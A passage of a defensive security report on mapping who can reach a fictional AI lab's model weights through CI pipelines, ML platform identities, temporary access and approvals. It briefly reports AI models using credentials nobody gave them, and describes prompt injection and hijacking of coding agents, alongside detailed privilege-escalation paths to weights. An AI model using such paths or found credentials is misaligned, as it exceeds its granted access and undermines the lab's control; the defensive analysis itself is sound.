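| Who | Any branch | Protected environment |
|---|---|---|
| People with push rights | Yes, by running changed code on a new branch | Not alone |
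| Apps and tokens that can edit workflow files | Yes | Not alone |
| Suppliers of third-party pipeline components | Yes, if an accepted job runs their component | Yes, if an approved job runs their component |
| Administrators of self-hosted runners | Yes, if an accepted job runs on their machine | Yes, if an approved job runs on their machine |
| Organisation owners | Yes | Yes, after changing the environment's rules |

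Code review gives little protection under the any-branch rule. Reviewers normally see a change when its author asks to merge it into the main branch, but the author can run it on another branch first. GitHub's CODEOWNERS feature, which assigns reviewers to particular files, has the same limit. In *Action Required*, Kubo, Kanei and colleagues (2026) found CODEOWNERS in only 7.1% of 338,812 public repositories that use GitHub's pipelines.

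A lab can also tie the role to one workflow file, as Terrateam's *Hardening AWS OIDC* recommends, so that a new workflow can't assume the role. On GitHub, the rule can require the main branch's copy of the file, so an engineer who edits the file on another branch gets a token that doesn't match. The rule fails if the approved file runs scripts from the engineer's branch, because the engineer can change those scripts instead.

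An environment rule works only if the environment has the right settings. When a job names an environment, GitHub leaves the branch out of the subject, so the cloud can't check the branch from that field. A lab that replaces a main-branch rule with a rule that names an unprotected environment therefore lets in more people. Mechanical Rock's *Bypassing Github branch protection with Environments* (2023) describes this weakness. TrustFix found that 13.9% of the workflows it scanned named an environment, but the name alone doesn't show whether the environment is protected.

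Third-party components are a problem under both rules because they run inside the job, after any approval. A workflow usually refers to a component by a version tag, which the component's owner can move to different code. Pinning the component to a fixed code version keeps the workflow from running the different code. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that 71% of organisations never pin components. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to move the tags of two security scanners, Trivy and KICS, to malicious versions. Even a pinned component can load others that are not pinned.

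Self-hosted runners are machines that the lab operates itself. In Rezonate's 2023 study *From GitHub to Account Takeover*, researchers set up such a runner and copied the token as it passed through. Any administrator of a runner could do the same. If the lab doesn't reset the machine between jobs, someone who runs an ordinary job on it may be able to tamper with the next one. GitHub's tokens record whether the runner is self-hosted, so the lab can write a rule that excludes these machines.

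Outsiders can sometimes control a job by proposing a change, called a pull request, to a public repository. GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger withholds write permissions and secrets by default. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, grants them so that automation can do tasks such as labelling. If a workflow with that trigger runs the proposed code, anyone who can open a pull request may control the job. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had a workflow with either a dangerous trigger or a related flaw that let text, such as a title, run as a command. That figure does not measure how many of those workflows could reach a cloud role.

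TrustFix counts 743 public repositories as critically vulnerable because they use federation, publish the role's name and run jobs on ordinary pull requests. The count is probably too high, because a job can request a token only if it has write permission for tokens, which the default settings deny to pull requests from strangers. TrustFix also suggests moving such workflows to `pull_request_target` with extra controls, whereas Datadog Security Labs advises avoiding that trigger whenever possible. A builder should mark these edges as possible until someone has checked the workflow's trigger and settings.

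### Trust policies that let strangers in

Several teams have tested real trust policies by collecting role names from public workflow files and trying to assume the roles from their own repositories. Datadog Security Labs tried more than 500 roles from over 275 AWS accounts and reported getting into "a number" of them, but didn't give the figure. Rezonate tested about 1,500 roles and service accounts on AWS and Google Cloud, and dozens had no condition on the subject. It also tested 20 organisations for a wildcard in the organisation name and found one it could exploit.

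These scans cover only roles whose names were public, so the rate among private repositories could be higher or lower. Inexperience was not the only cause, since Rijal, Nipper and Emek found the flaw in several of AWS's own roles, including one labelled "admin" (*Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*).

A British government role had the flaw even though its source code appeared to include the right condition. The code listed two conditions under the same name, and Terraform, the tool that created the role, silently kept only the second. Datadog's researchers could use the role to read private code and could have changed it. The government team fixed the role within 26 hours and found no sign of misuse. A graph builder should therefore read trust policies from the cloud account, not from the code that was supposed to create them.

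AWS now refuses to create GitHub roles without a subject condition. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* dates the change to September 2023, while Datadog Security Labs dates it to June 2025 and adds that older roles can still have the flaw. Customers can also still write a condition that is too broad. Boost Security Labs' *Sleeper Squats* calls rules that accept any branch "extremely common" and says rules that accept a whole organisation are even more common, but gives no count.

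A precise rule can also become unsafe later if an organisation gives up its GitHub name, because a stranger can then register that name, recreate the repository and receive tokens with the old subject. *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) showed that this attack worked on GitHub, GitLab and Terraform Cloud. AppSec Labs reports that 14% of the names trusted by AWS accounts were no longer registered, and that strangers could take over almost a quarter of the Azure identities that trust GitHub's pipelines. *Are namespace reuse attacks now a cloud OIDC trust risk?* (NHI Mgmt Group) adds that, on average, more than 12 program identities still trusted a repository under each deleted name.

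GitHub's remedy is to add permanent ID numbers to the subject. The first version, released in April 2026, put a hyphen between name and number. Boost Security Labs found that an attacker could register an organisation whose name matched the combined text, and GitHub withdrew the feature within a day. The current version separates them with @, which GitHub names cannot contain. It applies automatically to repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, so the graph builder has to check that every name in an old rule still belongs to the lab.

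AWS logs the subject of each token that a role accepts. Searching those logs for repositories outside the lab's organisation can reveal an edge that someone has already used.

### From a software package to administrator rights

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a 2025 intrusion that used a pipeline to gain full control of a company's AWS environment. In August, attackers added credential-stealing code to Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. When a developer at the company opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, the plugin updated itself and ran the malicious code, which stole the developer's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository.

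Two days later, an intruder that Google tracks as UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub environment. It planted malicious pipelines that exposed the credentials of a GitHub service account. The next day it used that account to get temporary AWS credentials through the company's legitimate trust relationship with GitHub. The AWS credentials were for a role that deployed infrastructure through CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates resources from a template. The role could also create other roles, and the intruder used it to create one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the token was stolen.

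developer's GitHub token → GitHub service account → deployment role → new administrator role

The pipeline edge in this chain runs from the GitHub service account to the deployment role. The last edge is what Hu and colleagues call permission delegation, because CloudFormation created the new role on the intruder's behalf. With administrator rights, the intruder read files in the company's S3 buckets, decrypted application keys and destroyed production servers and databases. The company detected the activity three days after the first compromise and removed the intruder's access.

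Google blames an overly permissive role and does not publish the trust policy's subject rule, so it is unclear whether a narrower rule would have helped. Google recommends that deployment roles have no standing permission to create roles, and that roles used only to maintain existing infrastructure be limited to updating it. That limit may not be enough, because an update can add resources to a deployment. A graph builder should keep the edge to administrator rights until neither the deployment role nor any role that CloudFormation uses for it can create roles or attach policies to them.

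In another case in Google's report, the group UNC4899 tricked a developer into opening a malicious archive, then moved from the developer's workstation into the company's Google Cloud environment. The company ran its software on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs in containers. The intruders reconfigured the company's pipeline so that it logged the tokens of service identities. They used one token, from a highly privileged pipeline account, to gain administrator rights over the cluster, though not over the whole cloud environment. They later found database credentials stored with another program and stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

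The edge there ran from the right to change the pipeline's configuration to the pipeline's service identity and involved no outside trust policy. A graph builder that looks only for federation would miss it.

Malicious packages can also run on the pipeline's machines. Wiz's *State of SDLC Security 2026* (2026) found that 78% of the machines infected in the Shai-Hulud campaign were pipeline runners and the rest were developers' machines. A package that runs inside an accepted job can request the job's token, so the attacker does not have to steal a developer's credentials first.

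### How one trust rule adds 114 people

The fictional lab uses a GitHub pipeline to prepare finished models for customers. The pipeline's jobs can take on the Release role, whose trust policy accepts jobs from any branch of one repository. At the lab, 120 engineers can push to that repository, including the six administrators.

Any of them can create a branch, change the workflow and run it with Release's permissions:

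push to any branch → pipeline job → Release → weights

The lab requires a second person to review changes to its cloud policies and main branch. This path changes neither, so the edges are certain. The six administrators were already counted, which leaves 114 new people. The five help-desk staff cannot push code, but they still have their path through the administrators' accounts. The count therefore rises from 11 to 125.

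The other groups in the comparison table add nobody. The pipeline uses no third-party components or apps and runs on GitHub-hosted machines, and the organisation's owners are all among the six administrators.

The administrators now have two routes to the weights, so an administrator who gives up the right to assume Release directly can still reach it by pushing code.

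## Adding the service identities of machine-learning platforms

All 125 people counted so far in the fictional lab reach the weights through Release. Train, the other role that can read them, belongs to the training jobs, and the graph does not yet include the systems that start those jobs. Those systems run under many service identities, several of which can read checkpoints.

### Why running a job amounts to reading its files

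A training job's service identity usually needs to read checkpoints as well as write them, because the job must load the latest one to resume after a machine fails.

The cloud checks which account makes a request, not the purpose of the code. A script that loads a checkpoint to resume training sends the same read request as one that steals it. Anyone who chooses a job's code can therefore use all the permissions of the job's account. A graph represents this with a run-as edge from the person to the account.

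SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, runs each job under an execution role. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* gives a single trust policy for all such roles, and that policy names SageMaker but no people. To find the people, a graph builder has to look for two other permissions, one to start a job and one to assign it a role (`iam:PassRole`). A person has a run-as edge to role R under this condition:

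(start a job AND pass role R) OR change the code of something that already runs as R

The second alternative is easy to miss because AWS checks permission to pass a role only when someone sets the role, as Grzelak (2025) explains in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*. A person who can later change a notebook's startup script gains the notebook's role without ever having had permission to pass it. Grzelak considers this a side effect of AWS's design rather than a vulnerability. He reported it to AWS but had no reply to publish.

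Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's equivalent, has a similar gap between the permissions needed to attach an identity and those needed to use it. According to Microsoft's *Manage access to Azure Machine Learning workspaces*, attaching an existing identity to a computing cluster requires a special role. Someone who only submits jobs to that cluster does not need that role, but their code runs on machines that hold the identity.

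### The identities in a training stack

Many labs run jobs on Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods and runs the pods on machines called nodes. Both nodes and pods can have identities.

| Identity | Who can run code as it | What it typically reads |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook role | The notebook's user, and anyone who can open the notebook or change its startup script | Datasets and often checkpoints |
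| Training-job role | Anyone who can submit jobs under it or change their code | Datasets and checkpoints |
| Platform service agent | Anyone whose code the platform runs under it | Often every bucket in a project |
| Cluster machine | Its administrators, and any pod that can get the machine's credentials | Software images and sometimes storage |
| Pod | Anyone who can start a pod under that identity | Whatever its job needs |
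| Job scheduler | Its administrators | Job files, and anything readable by the identities it can assign |
| Experiment tracker | Its administrators | Training results and often saved models |
| Evaluation job | Anyone who can add or edit a test | Finished models |
| Inference server | Anyone who can deploy a model or change the server's software | The models it serves |

Notebooks often have more users than their owners expect. In SageMaker Studio, someone who can create a sign-in link for another user's profile can open that profile and use its execution role. AWS's *Permissions management* includes a policy that limits each person to their own profile. On Google Cloud, permission to edit a notebook is separate from permission to reach the data its code uses, according to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*. An editor without data access could still insert code that a colleague later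 runs with the colleague's own rights, so the builder should draw a possible edge from the editor to the colleague.

A pod identity gives little protection if the pod can also obtain the credentials of the machine it runs on. In that case, anyone who can start a pod on the machine has an edge to the machine's identity.

A lab's own scheduler often keeps its list of authorised submitters in its settings, so a cloud export omits them. If the scheduler runs every job under one shared account, every submitter has an edge to that account. Experiment trackers can also hide identities that can read the weights. A tracker that fetches saved models under its own identity belongs in the target set, as do some model registries.

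### Default permissions on three platforms

The table compares identities and ready-made policies on SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI, which Google has renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

| Platform | Identity | Storage it can read | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | Role created in the console with the standard policy | Buckets or files with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in their names, and files with certain tags | Current in 2026 |
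| SageMaker | Role created by quick setup | Formerly every bucket in the account | AWS has narrowed the default, but older roles may keep the access |
| SageMaker | Role with the optional policy for jobs | Every bucket in the account | AWS introduced the policy in June 2026 |
| Vertex AI | Service agent for custom code | Every bucket in the project | Still had broad access in January 2026 |
| Vertex AI | Service agent for deployed AI agents | Every bucket in the project | Google recommends using a custom account instead |
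| Azure Machine Learning | Workspace's own identity | Storage in its resource group, through access keys | Narrower role since November 2024, but older workspaces need converting |

SageMaker's standard policy grants access to buckets based on their names. It doesn't grant access to a bucket named "weights", but it does to SageMaker's default bucket, whose name starts with "sagemaker". If a training job saves its output in the default bucket, every role with the standard policy can access that output.

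More importantly, that policy also lets its holder pass any role in the account to SageMaker, according to AWS. A notebook with this policy can therefore start a job under any other execution role, including one that reads the weights. If 20 execution roles have the policy, each has an edge to the other 19, which makes 380 edges. A graph builder can replace these edges with one extra node representing the right to pass any role to SageMaker.

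The newer policy for jobs does not allow its holder to pass roles, but it gives wider access to storage. The holder can read and write every bucket in the same account, and decrypt files there with customer-managed keys if the key policies permit it. The policy gives no access to buckets in other accounts, so a lab that uses it should keep finished weights in a separate account, where a job from an unrelated project cannot read them.

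Google creates the service agents and grants each one a predefined role on the whole project, so a lab may have powerful identities that none of its staff created. For permissions that the lab assigns, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* recommends custom roles, which can leave out permissions a job does not need.

The narrower role that Microsoft introduced in 2024 for the identity of an Azure Machine Learning workspace gives model weights only limited extra protection. The old role, Contributor, covered nearly everything in the workspace's resource group. The new role still includes every management operation on storage accounts, including listing the access keys, so the identity can still read the data wherever the lab has left those keys enabled. Supplying a different identity may not help, because Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and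 other services* requires that identity to have Contributor rights on the storage account.

In Azure, the Reader role and security group ownership also create edges, though less obviously. A user with the Reader role on a workspace can see the credentials it stores for its data sources, and so may be able to open the storage directly. If a security group controls access to the workspace, the group's owner can add themselves to the group and gain its access, even if they had no role on the workspace before.

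### Published paths through these platforms

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two attack paths in Vertex AI in 2024. *ModeLeak* describes the first, in which permission to create a custom training job gave access to a service agent that could read and write every bucket in the project.

In the second path, Unit 42 deployed an altered model that ran under an account able to read the other models deployed in the same project. These included adapters, the additional weights produced by fine-tuning a language model. Google's console had no option to export the fine-tuned language models, but the account could read the bucket that held their adapters. An attacker without an account at the victim's company could have started this path by publishing a malicious model and waiting for someone there to deploy it. Google fixed both problems.

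Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) showed how an attacker could use a downloaded model to exploit SageMaker's old quick-setup role. Some models include code that SageMaker runs when it loads them, and the role let that code read and write to every bucket. Other AWS services keep scripts and deployment templates in those buckets, so an attacker could alter a template and gain administrator rights when an administrator next deployed it. The graph should therefore have an edge from any identity that can write to such a bucket to any identity that runs its contents, even if the bucket holds no weights.

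Later work examined Vertex AI again. Shparaga and Hasson's *Double Agent* (2026) covered deployed AI agents and Ray clusters, which spread machine-learning work across many machines. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) also covered deployed agents.

| Source | Right the attacker starts with | Identity gained | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2024 | Create a custom job | Service agent for custom code | Google fixed it |
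| Unit 42, 2024 | Deploy a model, or supply one that a victim deploys | Account that serves models | Google fixed it |
| Aqua Security, 2025 | Use a notebook, or supply a model that a victim loads | SageMaker quick-setup role | AWS narrowed the default and told affected customers to fix existing roles |
| Grzelak, 2025 | Change a notebook's startup script | The notebook's role | None published |
| Shparaga and Hasson, 2026 | View a Ray cluster | Service agent for custom code | Google said it was "working as intended" |
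| Shparaga and Hasson, 2026 | Update a deployed AI agent | Service agent for deployed agents | Google said it was "working as intended" |
| Unit 42, 2026 | Deploy an AI agent | Service agent for deployed agents | Google revised its documentation and recommended custom accounts |

Google's 2024 fix closed one route to the custom code service agent, but Shparaga and Hasson found another. They needed only the permissions in Vertex AI's Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only. The console gave viewers full control of the Ray cluster's main machine, and that machine held the service agent's credentials. A graph builder that skips roles with harmless names would miss this edge. If a provider considers such behaviour intended, the edge should stay in the graph until someone tests it again.

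These studies also show why a graph built from permissions alone can contain false edges. The service agent on the Ray cluster had permission to create credentials for other accounts, but its token's scope, a separate restriction on which Google services it could call, blocked those operations. Unit 42 found the reverse with deployed agents, whose tokens had scopes for Gmail and Google Drive but no permission to open anyone's data there. An edge that relies on such a token therefore needs both the permission and the scope.

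The researchers' tests in their own environments show that these paths worked, but not that anyone had used them to steal weights. Palo Alto Networks, Aqua Security and XM Cyber, which employs Shparaga and Hasson, sell products that protect against such attacks.

### AI agents as principals

An AI agent is a program that uses a model's output to choose its next action, such as editing code or starting a training job. It needs access tokens to take these actions, so it belongs in the graph as a principal. Its outgoing edges lead to every identity whose tokens it holds. Its incoming edges come from the people who can change its instructions, tools or software.

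An outsider may also be able to influence an agent by placing instructions in a web page or document that it reads. This does not always work, so the edge is possible rather than certain. Jobs can also instruct agents, because SageMaker's new policy for jobs includes permission to call AI agents running in the same account. Anyone who can submit a job under that policy may therefore be able to use those agents' rights.

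Coding agents often run under an engineer's own login, so the cloud's records show only the engineer. The graph builder has to add the agent as a separate node with an edge to the engineer's account. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, describes an attack on a software company in which an intruder took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a malicious package. After the developer's machine installed it, the attacker collected GitHub tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal repositories. If any of those repositories had controlled a pipeline with access to weights, the attack path would have continued into the cloud.

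In safety tests, AI models have sometimes used credentials that nobody gave them. A graph builder should therefore include credentials that an agent could find on its machine as well as those assigned to it. It should also treat each agent, like each employee, as a possible starting point for an attack path, because an agent might misuse its access without an outside attacker.

An agent is easier to analyse when it has its own account, limited to the jobs it has to start, than when it uses an engineer's login. Mandiant recommends keeping raw keys and long-lived tokens where coding tools cannot read them.

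### Narrowing what a job can do

A separate identity for each job limits what one malicious job can read. AWS notes in its archived guidance on permissions that many customers use a single execution role for training, processing and hosting models. If 50 training runs share one role, code in any of them can read all 50 sets of checkpoints, whereas a run with its own role can read only its own set. The benefit disappears if every researcher can submit jobs under all 50 roles, so the lab also has to limit who can pass each role.

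A write-only role goes further and lets a job save checkpoints but not read the stored copies. The job still has to recover from failures, so a separate restore identity has to load its latest checkpoint. Only the scheduler should be able to use that identity, and only for the same run. This protects earlier checkpoints and other runs, but the current weights are in the job's memory, where its own code can read them. Fine-tuning jobs also need to read the model they start from.

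AWS's narrower sample policies for training limit jobs to named buckets and paths, but grant both read and write access to the output path. A lab that wants write-only roles has to remove the read permission itself.

A write-only role also needs limits on where it can write. Unit 42 notes that files in pickle, a common Python format, can run code when a program opens them. If a job can replace a pickled checkpoint that an evaluation job later loads, it has an edge to the evaluation job's identity. Limiting the job to creating new files in its run's own folder removes that edge, provided other jobs do not load those files automatically. A file format that cannot contain code removes it more reliably.

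Since the job's own code can always read the weights in memory, the lab also has to control that code. It can require a second person to review the code, have its build system sign the approved version, and let the scheduler run only signed versions. One researcher's right to submit a job then no longer gives them a path, because they also need a colleague's approval:

(submit a job AND get its code approved) → Train → weights

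The signature has to cover everything the job runs, including its libraries and startup scripts. The scheduler's administrators must not be able to switch off the check on their own, because they would then still have an attack path.

Reviewing every job would heavily burden researchers who run many small experiments a day. A lab can reserve review for jobs that can read its most valuable models, and let other jobs run without it under identities that have no access to those weights. AWS's guidance describes a similar separation for production systems, in which a scheduler starts the jobs and people cannot reach the environment from their notebooks.

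Some unwanted role assignments will probably get through, but monitoring can catch some of them. Elastic's detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* prompts analysts to check whether the role has more rights than the person who passed it. The lab needs a separate alert for changes to startup scripts, which the rule does not cover because they don't involve passing a role.

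### A second route for 40 researchers

The fictional lab's scheduler accepts training jobs from 40 researchers and runs them all under Train. Nobody reviews or signs the code. Each of them has a certain path:

submit a job → Train → weights

All 40 are among the 120 engineers who can push code to the release repository, so the graph already included them and the total stays at 125. Their new route does not depend on the old one, which runs through the GitHub pipeline and Release. If the lab corrected the pipeline's trust policy, all 40 could still copy the weights with a training job.

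## Representing temporary, approved and emergency access

In the fictional lab, six administrators can assume Release at any time without approval. Many companies replace such standing access with temporary, just-in-time elevation. This complicates the graph because an export shows only who holds a role at the moment someone runs it.

Suppose thirty engineers at a company can each activate an administrator role in five minutes, and each uses it for one hour a week at a random time. An export of current role holders would show no administrators 84% of the time ((167 ÷ 168)³⁰ ≈ 0.84). But an attacker who took over any of the thirty accounts might be an administrator five minutes later.

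### Active, eligible and approvable access

To avoid this error, a graph needs a separate type of edge for each kind of access.

| Access | What the person must do to use the role | What the edge should record |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing | End date, if any |
| Eligible | Activate it | Maximum duration and authentication requirement |
| Approvable | Activate it and get someone else's approval | Maximum duration, authentication requirement and approvers |

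Microsoft uses "eligible" for both of the last two, and says an eligible person gets the same access as a permanent holder but doesn't need it all the time. The backward search from the weights should therefore follow eligible edges as well as active ones. Otherwise a lab could reduce its count to zero by making everyone eligible, even if each person could still activate the role alone.

### Just-in-time elevation on three clouds

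Microsoft's tool for temporary and approved access is Privileged Identity Management (PIM). It covers Entra roles, Azure resource roles and group membership, according to Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026). A graph builder can read PIM's rules on duration, approval and multifactor authentication through Microsoft's API and copy them onto the graph's edges.

The builder has to read those rules separately for each role and resource. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* explains that a resource group does not inherit its subscription's settings. A lab could require approval for a storage role on the subscription and still let people activate the same role on the resource group without approval.

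The multifactor setting can also be weaker than it looks, because a user who has already passed a multifactor check in the same session may not have to pass another to activate a role. An attacker with a stolen session could then activate the role without the user's second factor. Compass Security found that many organisations rely on the multifactor setting alone, even for Global Administrator.

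A stricter option, called an authentication context, requires the user to meet a Conditional Access rule at activation, such as signing in again with a security key. Compass Security found that an attacker may still be able to use a newly issued token to activate a role within five minutes of the user's sign-in. According to Microsoft, a user who has signed in again for one role can activate others within the next ten minutes without repeating the check.

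Google's equivalent is Privileged Access Manager. An administrator creates an entitlement, which Google Cloud's *PAM overview* describes as a list of who may request access, which roles they receive and for how long, and which can also require a justification and approval. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* says the tool removes the roles when the grant ends, although the removal takes time to spread through the system. Between grants, the requester doesn't hold the roles, so an ordinary policy export won't record them and the builder has to export the entitlements too. An entitlement on a folder needs edges to the projects inside it, because requesters can use the entitlement to request access to those projects.

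On AWS, every session under an assumed role is temporary, but assuming the role involves no approval step. Anyone allowed to assume the role can start a new session when the old one ends, so their edge is active. A lab can add approval in the system that decides who may assume the role. For example, it can limit the role to members of an Entra group and use PIM to make people eligible to join that group. The eligible edge is then in Entra ID, so an AWS export doesn't contain it.

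### How BloodHound represents eligible roles

SpecterOps' BloodHound has three edge types for representing temporary and approved access. *AZHasRole* covers active roles, including temporary activations. *AZRoleEligible* covers people who can activate a role, and they also have an *AZHasRole* edge while the role is active. *AZRoleApprover* links approvers to the role whose requests they can approve.

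BloodHound adds anyone eligible for a Tier Zero role to Tier Zero, its category for the most powerful identities and systems, according to SpecterOps' *v7.6.0* release notes. In the thirty-engineer example, all thirty would be in Tier Zero even if none had activated the role. The collector needs an extra read permission to gather eligibility data. Since May 2026, BloodHound has also listed the roles a person can activate or approve beside their node, according to SpecterOps' *2026-05-28 Release Notes* (2026).

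These edges are for Entra roles, but access to Azure storage usually comes from Azure resource roles. Bishop Fox's *IS_RBAC_ELIGIBLE* describes an edge for eligible resource roles in another graph tool. The edge includes the role's scope and when the eligibility starts and ends. A lab that uses BloodHound could add a similar edge through OpenGraph.

It is also unclear how far BloodHound's path search follows the new edges. Kohler says BloodHound detects paths that rely on eligible roles, but SpecterOps's lists of traversable and non-traversable edges include neither the eligible edge nor the approver edge. A defender can check by creating a harmless eligible role in a test environment and seeing whether the search finds a path through it.

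### What short-lived credentials change

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. If someone copies a one-hour credential from a log the next day, it will have expired, but a permanent key would still work.

An hour can still be long enough to steal a model. At one gigabit per second, the 140-gigabyte working copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 19 minutes to download, and the full 840-gigabyte checkpoint takes just under two hours. Compass Security recommends limiting activations of the most powerful roles to two to four hours, and found that many organisations allow more than four.

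A person who is eligible for a role can request a new credential after the old one expires. An attacker who controls that person's account can do the same if they can meet the role's activation requirements. The graph should therefore keep the edge from the account to the role after each credential expires.

An attacker with a stolen refresh token may not need to activate the role. In Entra ID, an application exchanges a refresh token for new short-lived access tokens. The attacker can wait for the real user to activate the role, then use the refresh token to get an access token that carries the role's rights. Compass Security notes that a stolen refresh token can last up to 90 days if there is no session limit, and that renewal can extend this period.

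Kohler considers PIM properly configured when it requires multifactor authentication for activation, because an attacker who controls the user's computer still can't activate the role. But the attacker may be able to wait for the real user to pass the check. The graph should therefore have an edge from the user's session to the role unless other controls block a stolen token. One such control is a Conditional Access rule that requires eligible users to work from managed devices at all times. Microsoft suggests this rule because a check at activation doesn't restrict where users use the role afterwards.

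### Requiring two people

Approval turns one person's right into a combination of rights. In the graph, it is a hyperedge with two starting points:

(control the requester's account AND control an approver's account) → role

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) reports that an employee who needs access to model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic says these controls make a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

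The security standard behind Anthropic's measures puts insiders who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights in the same category as insiders with persistent access, and excludes both from its scope. Requiring a second approval would still hinder a dishonest employee acting alone, but Anthropic does not claim that its measures stop such insiders. It also said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them.

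Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for RAND's highest security level is stricter. It calls for dual authorisation of sensitive operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted of five staff categories, so two ordinary researchers could not approve each other's requests. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule especially important because private companies can't vet staff well enough to rule out a sophisticated adversary.

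The draft accepts two ways of enforcing this rule, and they produce different graphs. One is an approval workflow, in which a program checks that both people have agreed. The program's administrator may be able to skip the check, so the graph needs a separate edge from that administrator to the role. The other is split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic key and neither part works alone. An administrator of this system gains no access unless they can obtain both parts or the assembled key.

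### How one person can pass a two-person check

An approval system checks accounts, and one person may control two of them. If E is the set of accounts that can request a role and A is the set that can approve it, a person passes alone if they control

an account e in E AND an account a in A, where e ≠ a

The defender can search backwards from E and from A and look for people who appear in both results, as with the other combinations of rights. Administrators who approve one another's requests each appear in both results because of a single account. One account is enough only if the system allows people to approve their own requests, which Kohler calls a trivial route to higher privileges. Otherwise, the person must have two different accounts, one in each result.

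Someone who can reset other users' sign-in methods may be able to take over both the account that requests access and the account that approves it. SpecterOps' *AZPrivilegedAuthAdmin* describes an Entra role whose holders can reset any sign-in method for any user, including Global Administrators. An employee may also control both sides of a request by having an ordinary account on the approver list and a separate privileged account that can make requests.

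Approvers are easy to overlook because PIM does not require them to hold any role. A list of privileged accounts may omit them, and Entra ID's protections against account matching may not cover them. Practical 365's *Don’t Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight* explains that any one approver can approve a request. Microsoft recommends naming at least two. A longer list makes it more likely that someone is available, but gives an attacker more accounts to target.

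An approver can also be a program. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* says administrators can allow service accounts and AI agents to approve requests. If a requester can change the code or instructions of the agent that approves their requests, one person controls both the request and its approval.

People who can edit the approval rules don't need an approver's account. On Azure, an Owner or User Access Administrator can change the approver list or switch approval off. For Entra roles, a Privileged Role Administrator chooses the approvers. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation* recommends requiring approval to activate this role. Conditional Access administrators can weaken the authentication requirement, though this does not remove the approval requirement.

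Some approval rules apply only at certain times. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes a company where staff need a colleague's or manager's approval during business hours but get full access without it during on-call hours. Anyone who can use the on-call rule has an eligible edge, because an attacker can wait for on-call hours.

BloodHound does not yet model every two-person check. For a GitHub environment that bars people from approving their own deployments, it records the reviewer but not the two-person flow, which SpecterOps' *GH_ApprovesDeploymentTo* describes as "not currently modeled". The path search would miss someone who controls both the author's and the reviewer's accounts, so the defender has to check for that case separately.

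### Break-glass accounts

Approval and multifactor checks can lock every administrator out of a system, for example if a Conditional Access rule is wrong or the service that checks second factors fails. A break-glass account lets someone sign in and repair the fault. It has to be exempt from the controls that might be broken, so its powerful role is always active and needs no approval.

Exempting emergency accounts conflicts with the usual advice against permanently active privileged roles. A US defence checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-270335* (2025) requires auditors to report any such role, which, read literally, includes those held by emergency accounts. Compass Security also advises against permanently active roles but makes an exception for emergency accounts. The exception is reasonable if the lab has only one or two such accounts and treats each as a likely target.

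In the graph, a break-glass account has an active edge to every role it can use. Its incoming edges come from everyone who can obtain its credentials or reset its sign-in methods. If the lab keeps a security key in one safe and its PIN in another, with different people in charge of each, the edge requires both:

(open the first safe AND open the second safe) → break-glass account → its roles

Like the lab's other powerful accounts, the emergency account should exist only in the cloud. Its credentials should not be in a password vault that relies on the company's normal sign-in system, because the vault would be unavailable in the same emergency. A spare key at another site protects against a fire or a locked building, but the graph then also needs an edge to the account from whoever can open that site's safe.

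Every sign-in to the account should alert several people, including some who can't open the safes. The edge stays in the graph, because the alert prevents a theft only if someone responds before the 19-minute download finishes, day or night.

The lab should test the emergency access account on a schedule and whenever someone who had access to the credentials leaves. The test should confirm that the account can sign in under a simulated lockout and that the alert reaches the right people. Security staff can then compare the sign-in log with the list of tests and emergencies, and investigate any sign-in that matches neither.

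### Two-party approval for the Release role

The fictional lab now changes how its six administrators get the Release role. They become eligible to join an Entra group, and AWS lets only members of that group assume the role. Each activation lasts two hours and requires a security key and another administrator's approval. Changes to the approver list go through the lab's existing two-person review.

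An administrator can no longer get Release with their own account alone:

(control one administrator's account AND control another's) → Release → weights

The lab has added a second approver, but a single help-desk worker can still obtain Release by taking over two administrators' accounts. The worker resets both passwords, enrols a new security key for each account, requests Release from the first and approves the request from the second. All five help-desk staff therefore still have a certain path, though the administrators are more likely to notice two account takeovers than one.

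The administrators may have a similar path because they run the device management system, which one of them could use to try to approve a request through a colleague's computer. These edges count as possible until the lab finds out whether an approval requires the colleague to touch their security key again.

The approval rule also covers only people who assume the Release role directly. The GitHub pipeline still runs jobs under that role from any branch, without PIM, so all 120 engineers who can push code keep their path. They include the six administrators, so the total stays at 125.

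## Representing the cloud provider's own staff and systems

All 125 people in the fictional lab's count work for the lab. The lab's machines, storage and sign-in systems belong to other companies, whose employees and programs may also be able to reach the weights. The lab's graph omits those employees and programs because its exports cover only permissions inside the lab's own accounts.

### Where the export stops

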